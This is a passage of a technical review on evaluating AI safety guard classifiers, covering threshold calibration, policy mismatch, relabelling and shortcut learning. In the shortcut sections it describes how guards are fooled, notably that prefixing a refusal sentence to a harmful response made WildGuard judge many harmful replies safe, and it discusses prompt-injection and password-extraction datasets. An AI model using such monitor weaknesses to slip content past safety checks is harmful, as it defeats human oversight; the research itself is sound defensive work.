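*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation report for a security tool, measures how well one threshold serves several datasets. It sets a shared threshold with a 1% limit on false positives, then finds the threshold that would give 1% on each dataset separately. The standard deviation of the differences between the separate thresholds and the shared one shows how far the datasets disagree. The weakness of this measure is that it is in units of score. For a guard whose scores bunch near 1, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 may change the false positive rate more than raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 does for another guard. Listing each dataset's false positive rate at the shared threshold avoids the problem and is easier to read.

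Some guards have no usable threshold to tune. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text, one of which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the verdict. When false positives were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. The other guard, which outputs only a label, had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%, and its scores were spread out enough to tune a threshold. Guards that reason first may be more accurate at their default setting, but an operator who needs very few false alarms may have to accept the false positive rate at that setting.

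### Estimating prevalence without labels

A tester who has only unlabelled target items can still estimate the prevalence, under one strong assumption. The guard flags a share *q* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F* of the items. Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*),

with *R* and *F* measured on held-out source items. If the guard with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 10.95% of the target, the prevalence is 0.0595 / 0.85, or 7%. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this approach in 2018 for classifiers whose internals the user can't see. An older method, which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002, uses the scores themselves. It starts from the source prevalence, corrects every score with the odds formula above, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new prevalence, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It needs well-calibrated scores,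 which many guards don't have.

Both methods assume that the source and target differ only in their share of unsafe items, so unsafe items must look alike in both datasets, and so must harmless ones. Different harm policies break this assumption. Texts that only the source policy forbids count as harmless in the target, but the guard will flag them at a much higher rate than *F*.

The error can be large. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe flagged about half of the items in OpenAI Moderation. Combining that with the probe's recall and false positive rate on ToxicChat gives an estimated prevalence of 57%, when the true figure is 31%. Applying its OpenAI Moderation rates to ToxicChat gives an estimate of minus 32%. A tester can tell from a negative estimate that the assumption has failed, but 57% is plausible, so the tester could miss the error.

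If the inputs are otherwise similar, such an estimate is closer to the share of items that would be unsafe under the source policy, which is the wrong number for setting a threshold under the target policy. It is safer to label 300 random target items by the target's own rules. At a true prevalence of 7%, the resulting estimate will usually be within 3 percentage points of that, and the harmless items can go into the tuning split.

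## Separating different definitions from harder inputs

If a large gap remains after a tester has compared the two policies, estimated the label noise and checked the threshold, the next step is to relabel the target texts under the source dataset's harm policy. Scoring the guard model against the new labels shows how much of the gap comes from the texts and how much from the definitions.

### The three scores

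1. Score the guard on held-out source items with their own labels. Call this score *s*.
2. Draw a random sample of target items and score the guard on the target dataset's labels. This is *t*.
3. Have annotators label the same target items under the source policy, without seeing the published labels. Score the guard's existing verdicts against the new labels to get *r*.

The transfer gap then splits into two parts:

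*s* − *t* = (*s* − *r*) + (*r* − *t*).

The difference *s* − *r* measures the input shift, because only the texts change between those two scores, and *r* − *t* measures the definition mismatch, because only the labels change. All three scores need the same threshold and a metric that doesn't depend on prevalence, such as balanced accuracy.

Suppose an invented guard has *s* = 0.90, *r* = 0.84 and *t* = 0.72. Harder inputs cost it 6 points and different definitions cost it 12. This is how its verdicts on 1,000 target items might look:

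| Source policy | Target policy | Items | Guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 350 | 298 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 50 | 38 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 150 | 28 |
| Safe | Safe | 450 | 68 |

On the 200 items where the two policies disagree, the guard's verdict matches the source label 160 times and the target label 40 times. That difference of 120 items in 1,000 accounts for the 12 points. More training on varied text could recover some of the other 6 points but none of the 12. An operator who prefers the source policy can ignore the 12 points, because the guard scores 84% under that policy.

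Both parts have a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 items in each sample. The margin rises to about 5 points with only 300 target items, so the 6 points of input shift would be barely distinguishable from zero.

Statisticians use the same split for other kinds of model. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss by changing the inputs first and the labelling rule second. It also searches for subgroups where the loss is concentrated, after an expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the smallest drop worth reporting. A tester can similarly compute *r* − *t* for each harm category. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates such splits to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition of 1973, which economists use to explain pay gaps between groups.

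Researchers in most fields can't measure *r* directly. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts who has a job. The model is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Nobody can observe whether a person in Maryland would have had a job in West Virginia, so Cai and colleagues compare the two states only on the kinds of people common to both. They train a second classifier to predict which state a person lives in, and give the most weight to people whose state it can't predict. They count people who are rare or absent in West Virginia in a separate term, as input shift.

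Safety testers have an easier job, because annotators can apply a written policy to any text. If the source dataset's guidelines are unpublished, testers could use the method of Cai and colleagues instead, but it would probably leave few texts to compare when one dataset contains tweets and the other contains instructions to a chatbot.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. A tester could instead relabel the source items under the target policy and get a score *u*. Then *s* − *u* is the definition mismatch and *u* − *t* is the input shift. If *u* were 0.80, definitions would account for 10 points and inputs for 8. Both splits are valid, and they can differ because the two policies may disagree more often about one dataset's texts than about the other's. The version with *r* is more useful for judging a guard on new traffic because it measures the disagreement on that traffic.

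### How the relabelling can mislead

If annotators mislabel a random 5% of the 1,000 items, *r* falls from 0.84 to about 0.80. The harder inputs then seem to lower the score by 10 points and the different definitions by 8, so the inputs appear to have the larger effect when the definitions actually do. Errors on this scale are plausible. In *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), three annotators per item checked the safety labels of a sample from the paper's multilingual dataset, and the average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.46.

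The same annotators should therefore also label a few hundred source test items under the source policy. Their agreement with the published labels shows how faithfully they apply that policy. It also helps if they label the target sample under the target policy, because mistakes in the published target labels otherwise count as definition mismatch.

Relabelling items with a language model is cheaper than using annotators, but a model related to the guard may make the same mistakes as the guard. In the extreme case, the guard relabels the items itself and *r* is 1.00. The inputs then seem to raise the score by 10 points, and the definitions seem to lower it by 28.

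A milder version of this can easily happen. Kumar and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o to assign harm categories to WildGuardMix items, then tested Llama Guard 3 on the result. A larger Llama model helped settle conflicts and tended to call more items unsafe, so the choice of relabelling model also changed which items counted as unsafe. The relabelling model should come from a different family than the guard, and the tester should try it on source items first. If it matches the source labels no more often than the guard does, it can't be used to check the guard.

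The new labels have to follow the source policy, not a third policy that looks reasonable. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) audited existing datasets with a system in which two language models argue over whether a reply breaks a policy, citing passages from the policy, and a third model decides. One dataset labelled a reply recommending cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes as safe. The system called it unsafe under the MLCommons policy, and the researchers count the original label as a mistake. They may be right, but the original annotators weren't applying the MLCommons policy, so the labels could also differ because the definitions do. Only the dataset's own guidelines could settle that.

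The tester should compute all three scores at the source threshold and report retuned scores separately. If the tester instead retunes the threshold on the target labels before computing *t*, and *t* rises from 0.72 to 0.76, the definition mismatch shrinks to 8 points even though the policies differ as much as before. If the best threshold under the source labels would raise *r* to 0.87, then 3 of the 6 points of input shift come from a badly placed threshold and may be recoverable without retraining.

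**F1.** F1 depends on the share of items that are unsafe, which relabelling usually changes. Suppose a guard has 84% recall and a 16% false positive rate under both policies. If the source policy labels 10% of the target items unsafe and the target policy labels 30% unsafe, the guard's F1 is 51% for *r* and 76% for *t*. The definition mismatch is then minus 25 points in F1 but zero in balanced accuracy, which depends only on the guard's error rates.

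### Cheaper designs

A tester who can't relabel anything can drop the unsafe target items whose category the source policy doesn't cover. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, this would mean leaving out profanity when scoring Llama Guard 4. The method needs category labels, which ToxicChat lacks, and it removes only part of the mismatch. Two policies may both have a violence category but treat war stories differently. The filter also leaves in every text that only the source policy forbids, so a guard with a broad policy still gets false positives for following it.

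Another option is to report recall, which the mismatch doesn't affect. In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on datasets that label all harmful speech as positive. Some of their test sets counted only implicit hate, meaning veiled hostility without open abuse, and labelled openly abusive posts as negative. A classifier that flags open abuse has low precision on those test sets, so they reported recall alongside F1.

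Recall is a fair measure when the source policy forbids everything the target policy forbids, because every unsafe target item is then unsafe under both. When the source policy forbids only part of what the target policy forbids, the false positive rate is fair instead, because every safe target item is then safe under both. If each policy forbids something the other allows, neither metric is reliable.

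A third design scores the guard only on items that get the same label under both policies. In the invented example, that leaves 800 items, on which the guard's balanced accuracy is 0.85, close to *r*. This design also needs new labels, so it saves little unless a model supplies them. A tester could have a model relabel every item and keep those where its label matches the published one, without paying people to settle the rest. But disputed items are often borderline, so removing them makes the target look easier than it is. In the example, the guard catches 85% of the items that are unsafe under both policies, but 76% of those that are unsafe only under the source policy. The score on agreed items will therefore tend to understate the input shift.

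### GuardZoo's held-out test

GuardZoo, the merged benchmark from *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, is the largest test so far in which source and target items have labels from a single policy. Its taxonomy has 15 unsafe categories. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku relabelled its 32,460 items, which were drawn from nine datasets. A professional team of 20 to 30 annotators decided the 12,327 items on which the models disagreed.

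The paper calls the benchmark human-annotated, although models alone set 62% of the labels. It doesn't report how often the annotators agreed, or any human check of the items on which the models agreed. Google made both Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three labelling models, and ShieldGemma, one of the guards tested, so the two may share some errors. The other guards are from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, neither of which had a model among the labellers.

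The test holds out all 6,663 items from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The other seven datasets form the in-domain pool, split 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each guard was fine-tuned on the training split, so the source policy is GuardZoo's own. Each guard's in-domain score is therefore *s*, and its score on the held-out datasets is *r*.

The paper also introduces RouteGuard, a safety classifier made up of several models. A router selects the domains relevant to a conversation from five options: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. For each selected domain, a small expert model outputs the violated categories or "none". If the router selects no domain, the conversation counts as safe. The experts are fine-tuned versions of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and the best configurations use a larger Qwen3Guard as the router. To cover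 a new kind of threat, developers train one more expert and update the router on 20% of the data.

The scores below are percentages. The last two columns don't appear in the paper and follow from the arithmetic after the table.

| Model, after training on GuardZoo | In-domain accuracy | In-domain F1 | Held-out accuracy | Held-out F1 | Held-out recall (derived) | Held-out F1 at 58% prevalence (derived) |
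|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0 | 91.3 | 81.5 | 36.9 | 23–35 | 37–49 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.2 | 91.4 | 83.1 | 46.4 | 30–47 | 47–61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 | 90.5 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 62–96 | 74–92 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 83.9 | 65.6 | 64–100 | 75–94 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2 | 91.5 | 87.1 | 66.3 | 53–83 | 69–86 |

Judged by accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B loses 7.5 points, which looks mild. Judged by F1, it loses 54. The paper doesn't give the prevalence of the held-out set, but each pair of accuracy and F1 limits what it can be. Let *e* be the share of items the guard gets wrong, which is 1 minus accuracy. Since F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors), the correctly flagged items make up this share of the whole set:

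TP = F1 × *e* / (2 × (1 − F1)).

Qwen3Guard-8B correctly flagged 0.369 × 0.186 / (2 × 0.631), or 5.4%, of all items in the held-out set as unsafe. The unsafe items it missed can't exceed its total errors, 18.6% of the set, so at most 24% of the items are unsafe. ShieldGemma-9B correctly flagged 15.4% of the set, so at least that share is unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B's recall is therefore between 23%, if 24% of the items are unsafe, and 35%, if 15% are.

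Qwen3Guard-8B correctly flags 57% of the in-domain items as unsafe, so at least 57% of them are unsafe. This is consistent with GuardZoo's total of 16,423 unsafe items, since subtracting the 1,000 to 1,600 in the held-out set leaves an in-domain pool that is 57–60% unsafe. The guard's in-domain recall is therefore about 96% or more.

Recall doesn't depend on the share of items that are unsafe, so a change in that share can't explain the guard's loss of recall. It caught nearly every unsafe item in-domain but at most about a third in the held-out datasets. Its balanced accuracy fell from about 87% to between 61% and 63%. The labelling policy was the same throughout, so this drop of roughly 25 points comes from the change in inputs. The guard's 81.5% accuracy looked respectable because most held-out items were safe, and a program that flagged nothing would have scored 76–85%.

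For Llama Guard 3, by contrast, the entire 24-point fall in F1 may come from prevalence. Its balanced accuracy is about 87% in-domain and between 77% and 90% on the held-out set, so its input shift could be anywhere from 10 points to slightly below zero. The same applies to ShieldGemma-9B. The paper concludes that all the systems got worse on the held-out sources, but its safe-or-unsafe scores don't establish that for Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma-9B.

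RouteGuard-8B has the best held-out accuracy, but its F1 is practically the same as Llama Guard's because it raises fewer false alarms but misses more unsafe items. It has a clearer advantage in naming the right categories, with a micro F1 of 53.0 on unsafe items, compared with 46.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 23.1 for Qwen3Guard-8B. The paper suggests that separating the routing from the expert judgement makes the system more robust. The experts alone can't explain the result, since four simpler routers using the same experts had F1 scores of 29 to 54 on the held-out set.

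It is unclear why Qwen3Guard did so badly. Training on a set with 58% unsafe items should push a guard towards flagging too much on a set with 24% or less, but Qwen3Guard flagged too little. Fine-tuning may have damaged it. In Qwen's own tests, the original Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode had an F1 above 81 on both held-out datasets, which requires a recall of at least 68%. Those tests used the original labels, so the comparison isn't exact. Scoring the original guard on the relabelled items would show whether fine-tuning caused the problem. Computing the AUC of the fine-tuned guard would show whether it still ranked the items well and only had a badly placed cut-off.

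The main gap is *t*. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* doesn't score the fine-tuned guards on the original labels of ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, so the definition mismatch is unknown, though it probably isn't zero. About 7% of ToxicChat and 31% of OpenAI Moderation are unsafe by their original labels. At those rates, about 870 of the 6,663 held-out items (13%) would be unsafe, compared with between about 1,000 and 1,600 under GuardZoo's taxonomy. If GuardZoo's ToxicChat items are typical of that dataset, at least 150 items, and perhaps more than 700, went from safe to unsafe. Some of the change may come from labelling the whole conversation, since ToxicChat's annotators labelled only the prompt. Anyone with the fine-tuned guards could easily measure the mismatch, because the original labels are public.

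### How much of the gap is definitional

No published test of a guard model seems to report *s*, *r* and *t* together. Almohaimeed and colleagues come closest. They trained BERT, an older language model, on each of four hate speech datasets and tested it on seven. They then looked for training items that were probably responsible for the model's errors on 500 carefully labelled examples, and used GPT-4o to relabel those items. One set of runs used new labels in both the training and the test data, so it can't separate a better-trained classifier from a more favourable test. The new labels also reflect GPT-4o's criteria for harm, which may differ from the source dataset's. The choice of items matters as well. The search identified 8,343 of 16,907 items as influential in one dataset, but only 1,434 of 24,783 in another.

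Kumar and colleagues come closer to isolating *r* − *t*. They scored a range of guards on XSafety, a multilingual set of safety prompts, with labels under Llama Guard 3's policy and again under the Aegis policy. These are the F1 scores on the English prompts:

| Guard or moderation service | Llama Guard policy | Aegis policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.8 | 57.5 | −3.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.7 | 50.6 | −3.1 |
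| Aegis (stricter version) | 66.6 | 69.5 | +2.9 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5 version) | 72.1 | 74.9 | +2.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 58.0 | 60.1 | +2.1 |
| Google's moderation service | 50.4 | 55.7 | +5.3 |
| Perspective API | 27.6 | 33.9 | +6.3 |

The Llama Guard models and the Aegis guard each score about 3 points higher when the labels follow their own policy. Differing definitions may not fully explain these gaps, because Perspective and the two commercial services follow neither policy and also score higher under the Aegis labels. PolyGuard does too, although its developers trained it on Llama Guard 3's taxonomy. The Aegis policy may simply mark more prompts as unsafe, which would raise F1 for most guards. If so, the Aegis guard's gain is not evidence that its policy matters, and the policy mismatch lowers the Llama Guard models' scores by more than 3 points.

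The texts mattered far more than the policy in that test. With the Llama Guard policy fixed, Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 60.8 on the English prompts to 25.7 on those in other languages. But the Llama Guard and Aegis policies are more alike than many pairs of policies. Qwen's guard has strict and loose modes that treat borderline text differently, and its scores in the two modes differed by 12 to 15 points on three datasets. That gives a rough idea of how much a larger difference in definition can change scores, though some of those borderline items are probably hard or mislabelled.

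Fine-tuning results suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. The guards' accuracy on GuardZoo's in-domain test ranged from 45% to 77% before fine-tuning and from 87% to 89% afterwards. Learning GuardZoo's definitions must explain some of that convergence. But the guards also learned what the seven datasets look like, and Qwen3Guard's drop on the held-out sources suggests that this accounts for a large part of it.

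*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty et al., 2026) tested object detectors on images from other datasets, with ordinary scoring and with scoring meant to remove mismatches between label names. Removing the mismatches gave consistent but limited gains, and large drops remained, especially on driving street scenes. Object names are much easier to reconcile than harm policies, so definitions should matter more for guards. Many pairs of datasets also transferred much better in one direction than the other. The same is likely for safety datasets, since a guard trained on a broad policy and tested on a narrow dataset fails differently from one trained on a narrow policy and tested on a broad dataset. Estimates of *s* − *r* and *r* − *t* for one direction therefore shouldn't be used for the other.

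## Testing whether the classifier has learned to recognise datasets

Relabelling separates definition mismatch from input shift, but it doesn't show why a guard model does worse on new texts under the same policy. The texts may be harder. The guard may also have relied on shortcut cues, which are features that predict the label only because of how the training data was assembled. If all the harmful training prompts came from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a guard can score almost perfectly by recognising the source, which doesn't help on a dataset from anywhere else.

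### How construction leaves cues

Dataset builders usually collect harmful and harmless items in separate steps, which gives each set its own style. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured which words go with which label in WildGuardMix's training data. The five tokens most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts in that data tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands to write or create something. Tasawong and colleagues then strung words tied to the harmful label into meaningless lists. WildGuard and NemoGuard generally flagged more of these lists as the lists got longer, even though they contained no request.

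Responses have a similar problem. Dataset builders often get safe responses from a model with refusal training and harmful ones from a model without it. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix's training data, all labelled harmless. But a response can open with a refusal and then help anyway. They added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set, and WildGuard changed its verdict to harmless on 37.7% of them for at least one of three wordings, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences. A random split of the training data can't reveal this fault because it contains no refusals labelled harmful.

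Two guards were trained on data from Aegis 2.0, which includes 5,200 added varied safe responses. They changed their verdicts only 5.6% and 4.9% of the time, about as often as with neutral sentences. The guards differ in more than their training data, so this comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it.

The order of the text can also be a cue. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes datasets for training models to resist prompt injection in which the attack usually comes last, inside a tool's output, so a model can learn to distrust whatever comes last. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) points to formatting and words like "exploit" as cues in refusal training data. It argues that models learn such simple cues first, which leaves little pressure to learn to recognise intent.

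In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models' activations to separate a harmful dataset from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out items from the same two sources. But when the harmful training set was ForbiddenQuestions, they caught between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench's requests, depending on the language model. Flagging at random would have caught half. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench mostly contain instructions, so the probes may have learned that questions are harmful, which is the opposite of what a classifier would learn from WildGuardMix.

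### The leave-one-dataset-out study

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports the largest test of whether classifiers have learned to recognise datasets. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails, code or tool output.

Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of four language models and scored them in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled data at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. It had 17 rounds, because Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt.

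| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last row's two AUCs give a gap of 16.9, so one of the three figures is slightly off.)

The high scores in the second column are easy to get on this benchmark, because six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A program given only the name of each prompt's dataset could use that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score. From the sizes and class shares that Fomin lists, its AUC would be about 0.97. If it instead predicted each dataset's more common label, its accuracy would be about 90%. The Llama probe's accuracy on prompts from left-out datasets was lower, at 81.8%.

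Six datasets come with an official test split, which allows a comparison for each one. These are the Llama probe's accuracies:

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy on its test split | Accuracy when left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
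| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples, and Deepset's test split has only 116 items, so its 2.5-point gap could easily be chance. SafeGuard's small gap could mean that the probe learned something general, or that another training dataset resembles SafeGuard. Fomin warns that the test understates the problem when datasets were built the same way. About 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, are exact duplicates across datasets, so the training data still contained copies of some left-out prompts.

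Detection rates vary even more on the other datasets. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, where the attack is in a tool's output, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. An average over 17 datasets is therefore a poor predictor of a probe's detection rate on a new dataset.

Some of the AUC gap may come from how Fomin pooled the scores. A different probe scores each left-out dataset, and the pooled AUC ranks all the scores on one scale, even though the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Two probes that rank their own datasets perfectly can still produce a poor pooled AUC if one gives higher scores overall. Pooling can't explain the whole gap, because the AUC within a single left-out dataset also fell as low as 0.655, on the injection dataset BIPIA.

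The accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of labels, so testing on single-class datasets doesn't explain all of it. The probe may have learned shortcuts from single-class datasets, though, since they stayed in the training data.

### Different meanings of "malicious"

Fomin's gaps also arise partly because datasets define "malicious" differently, and a probe hasn't learned the definition used in a dataset it has never seen. In HarmBench, a prompt is malicious if it asks for something harmful. In BIPIA, an email or table is malicious because of an instruction embedded in it. In Mosscap, a prompt is malicious if it asks a chatbot for its password, which few harm policies would mention.

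Existing tools already differ in this way, each doing roughly what its developers built it to do. On the same benchmark, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4% of the harmful requests and 15.2% of the password attempts, while ProtectAI's injection detector flagged none of the harmful requests and all of the password attempts.

Fomin also left out whole categories of attack at once. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench fell from 71.1% when each was left out separately to 44.6% when both were left out. Over a third of the probe's success on these requests thus depended on having the other dataset in training. The remaining jailbreaks, injections and password attempts didn't make up for the loss. Leaving out one dataset is a fair test of new inputs only if another training dataset covers the same kind of harm.

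The study reports no scores on relabelled data, so we can't tell how much of the 8 to 16 points comes from policy mismatch. To isolate shortcut cues, a tester could restrict the leave-one-dataset-out test to datasets with similar labelling policies, or first relabel all the datasets under one policy.

### Finding the features that depend on one dataset

Fomin first checked whether a classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier was right 89.1% of the time on Llama activations and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into many features, few of them active at once and each ideally representing one concept. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time. These results show that the activations contain information about the source dataset, but not that the malicious-prompt probe uses it, since emails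 and trivia questions would be easy to tell apart in any benchmark.

The second check looks at the probe's coefficients. A linear probe gives each feature *j* a coefficient *w_j*, positive if the feature counts towards "malicious". Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset *i* in turn and defined a feature's retention as

retention of *j* = the minimum over *i* of *w_j* (without dataset *i*) / *w_j* (with all datasets).

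A value near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. Here is an invented case with three datasets:

| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a weapon | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Email header | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| The word "password" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.25 |

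The classifier associated the email header with malice mostly because dataset B consists of malicious emails. Without dataset C, it associates the word "password" with harmlessness.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama share varies with the cut-off, from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7, and with the number of features counted, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. The percentage is therefore not worth quoting without the cut-off, though some dataset-dependent features appear at every setting.

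Low retention doesn't prove that a feature has learned to recognise a dataset. Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features trace back to Mosscap, the main source of attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects such attempts for the right reason would still lose its coefficient when Mosscap is left out. But every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, so a feature that only recognises that system prompt would lose its coefficient too. To tell the two apart, a tester has to read the texts on which the feature is most active.

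Fomin then removed the identified shortcut features, and the average AUC on the left-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin concludes that other features compensate, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The measurement covers only datasets with both labels, while most of the shortcut features came from single-class ones, so it might miss some of the effect. Still, the evidence doesn't show that the 28% explains the 8.4-point gap.

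### Remedies that didn't close the gap

Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that tries to make models work on data sources absent from training. Fomin tried seven remedies of this kind, six on Llama and one on Gemma, with reasonable but not exhaustive tuning:

| Remedy | Change in left-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, in which the network also learns to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4, unstable between runs |
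| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting items by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless items | 0.0 within each dataset, −0.1 overall |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

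The published gaps between models are measured in AUC, so they aren't directly comparable with these changes, but four of the six accuracy gaps in the earlier table are above 16 points.

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative because it made things worse. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Fomin takes this as a sign that information about the dataset overlaps with information about malice, though not as proof that one depends on the other. The remedies may also have failed because none of the seven adds any prompts. If the training data has no harmless conversations that look like InjecAgent's, reweighting can't supply them.

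In an October 2026 follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved the left-out scores a little by changing what the probe reads. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On 13 benchmarks, the AUC on left-out data rose by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose scores were already high. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain seems to come from the request to classify. They explicitly do not claim to have closed the gap.

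They also largely avoided the pooling problem by ranking each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared set of harmless ones. This gives every malicious dataset its own AUC, even those that contain no harmless prompts.

Tasawong and colleagues tried to correct WildGuard's verdicts at test time. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. With the strongest correction for harmful-sounding words, average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0% and recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. F1 never rose by more than 1.2 points. Raising the threshold also trades recall for precision, so it isn't clear that the correction did anything more.

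The refusal cue was easier to remove. Feng and colleagues found the small part of each guard's network that responds to the misplaced refusal and switched it off without retraining. Across seven guards, the share of harmful responses missed because of the added sentence fell by about 79% on average, and ordinary F1 barely changed. They knew exactly which cue to remove and could generate examples of it. Fomin's general remedies don't require this information, but they can't make use of it either.

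### Checks for a single guard model

A tester who can't train 17 probes can still look for shortcut cues in four ways.

**Predicting the source from the text.** If the training data come from several sources, the tester trains a simple classifier to predict each text's source, then counts the labels in each source. Recognisable sources do little damage if each contains both labels in similar proportions. They are a problem when a source is both easy to recognise and nearly all one label. A safety classifier's score on a random test split is therefore informative only if it exceeds the accuracy of guessing each source's more common label, which was about 90% for Fomin's benchmark.

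One baseline is a classifier trained on surface features alone. The first version sees only features with no meaning, such as length, line breaks and punctuation. If it does well, the dataset has a construction problem. The second version sees word counts. Wang and colleagues found that such a classifier reached between 84% and 100% accuracy on their datasets, close to the accuracy of the probes. That result is harder to interpret, because the word "bomb" is real evidence about a request as well as a possible shortcut.

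Comparing the baseline with the guard on a second dataset helps. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. On XSTest, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On a separate set, built mostly from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sound harmful but aren't. So the probes detect more than the words, but part of what they detect is how alarming a prompt sounds.

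One test uses matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with nearly the same wording, such as XSTest's prompts about killing a person and killing a Python process. A classifier that reacts only to vocabulary gives both prompts the same verdict, so its accuracy is 50%. The clearest figure to report is the share of pairs with both verdicts correct. If any pairs are used for training, both prompts in a pair should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Tsatsos held out each type of harmless prompt together with its harmful counterpart for this reason.

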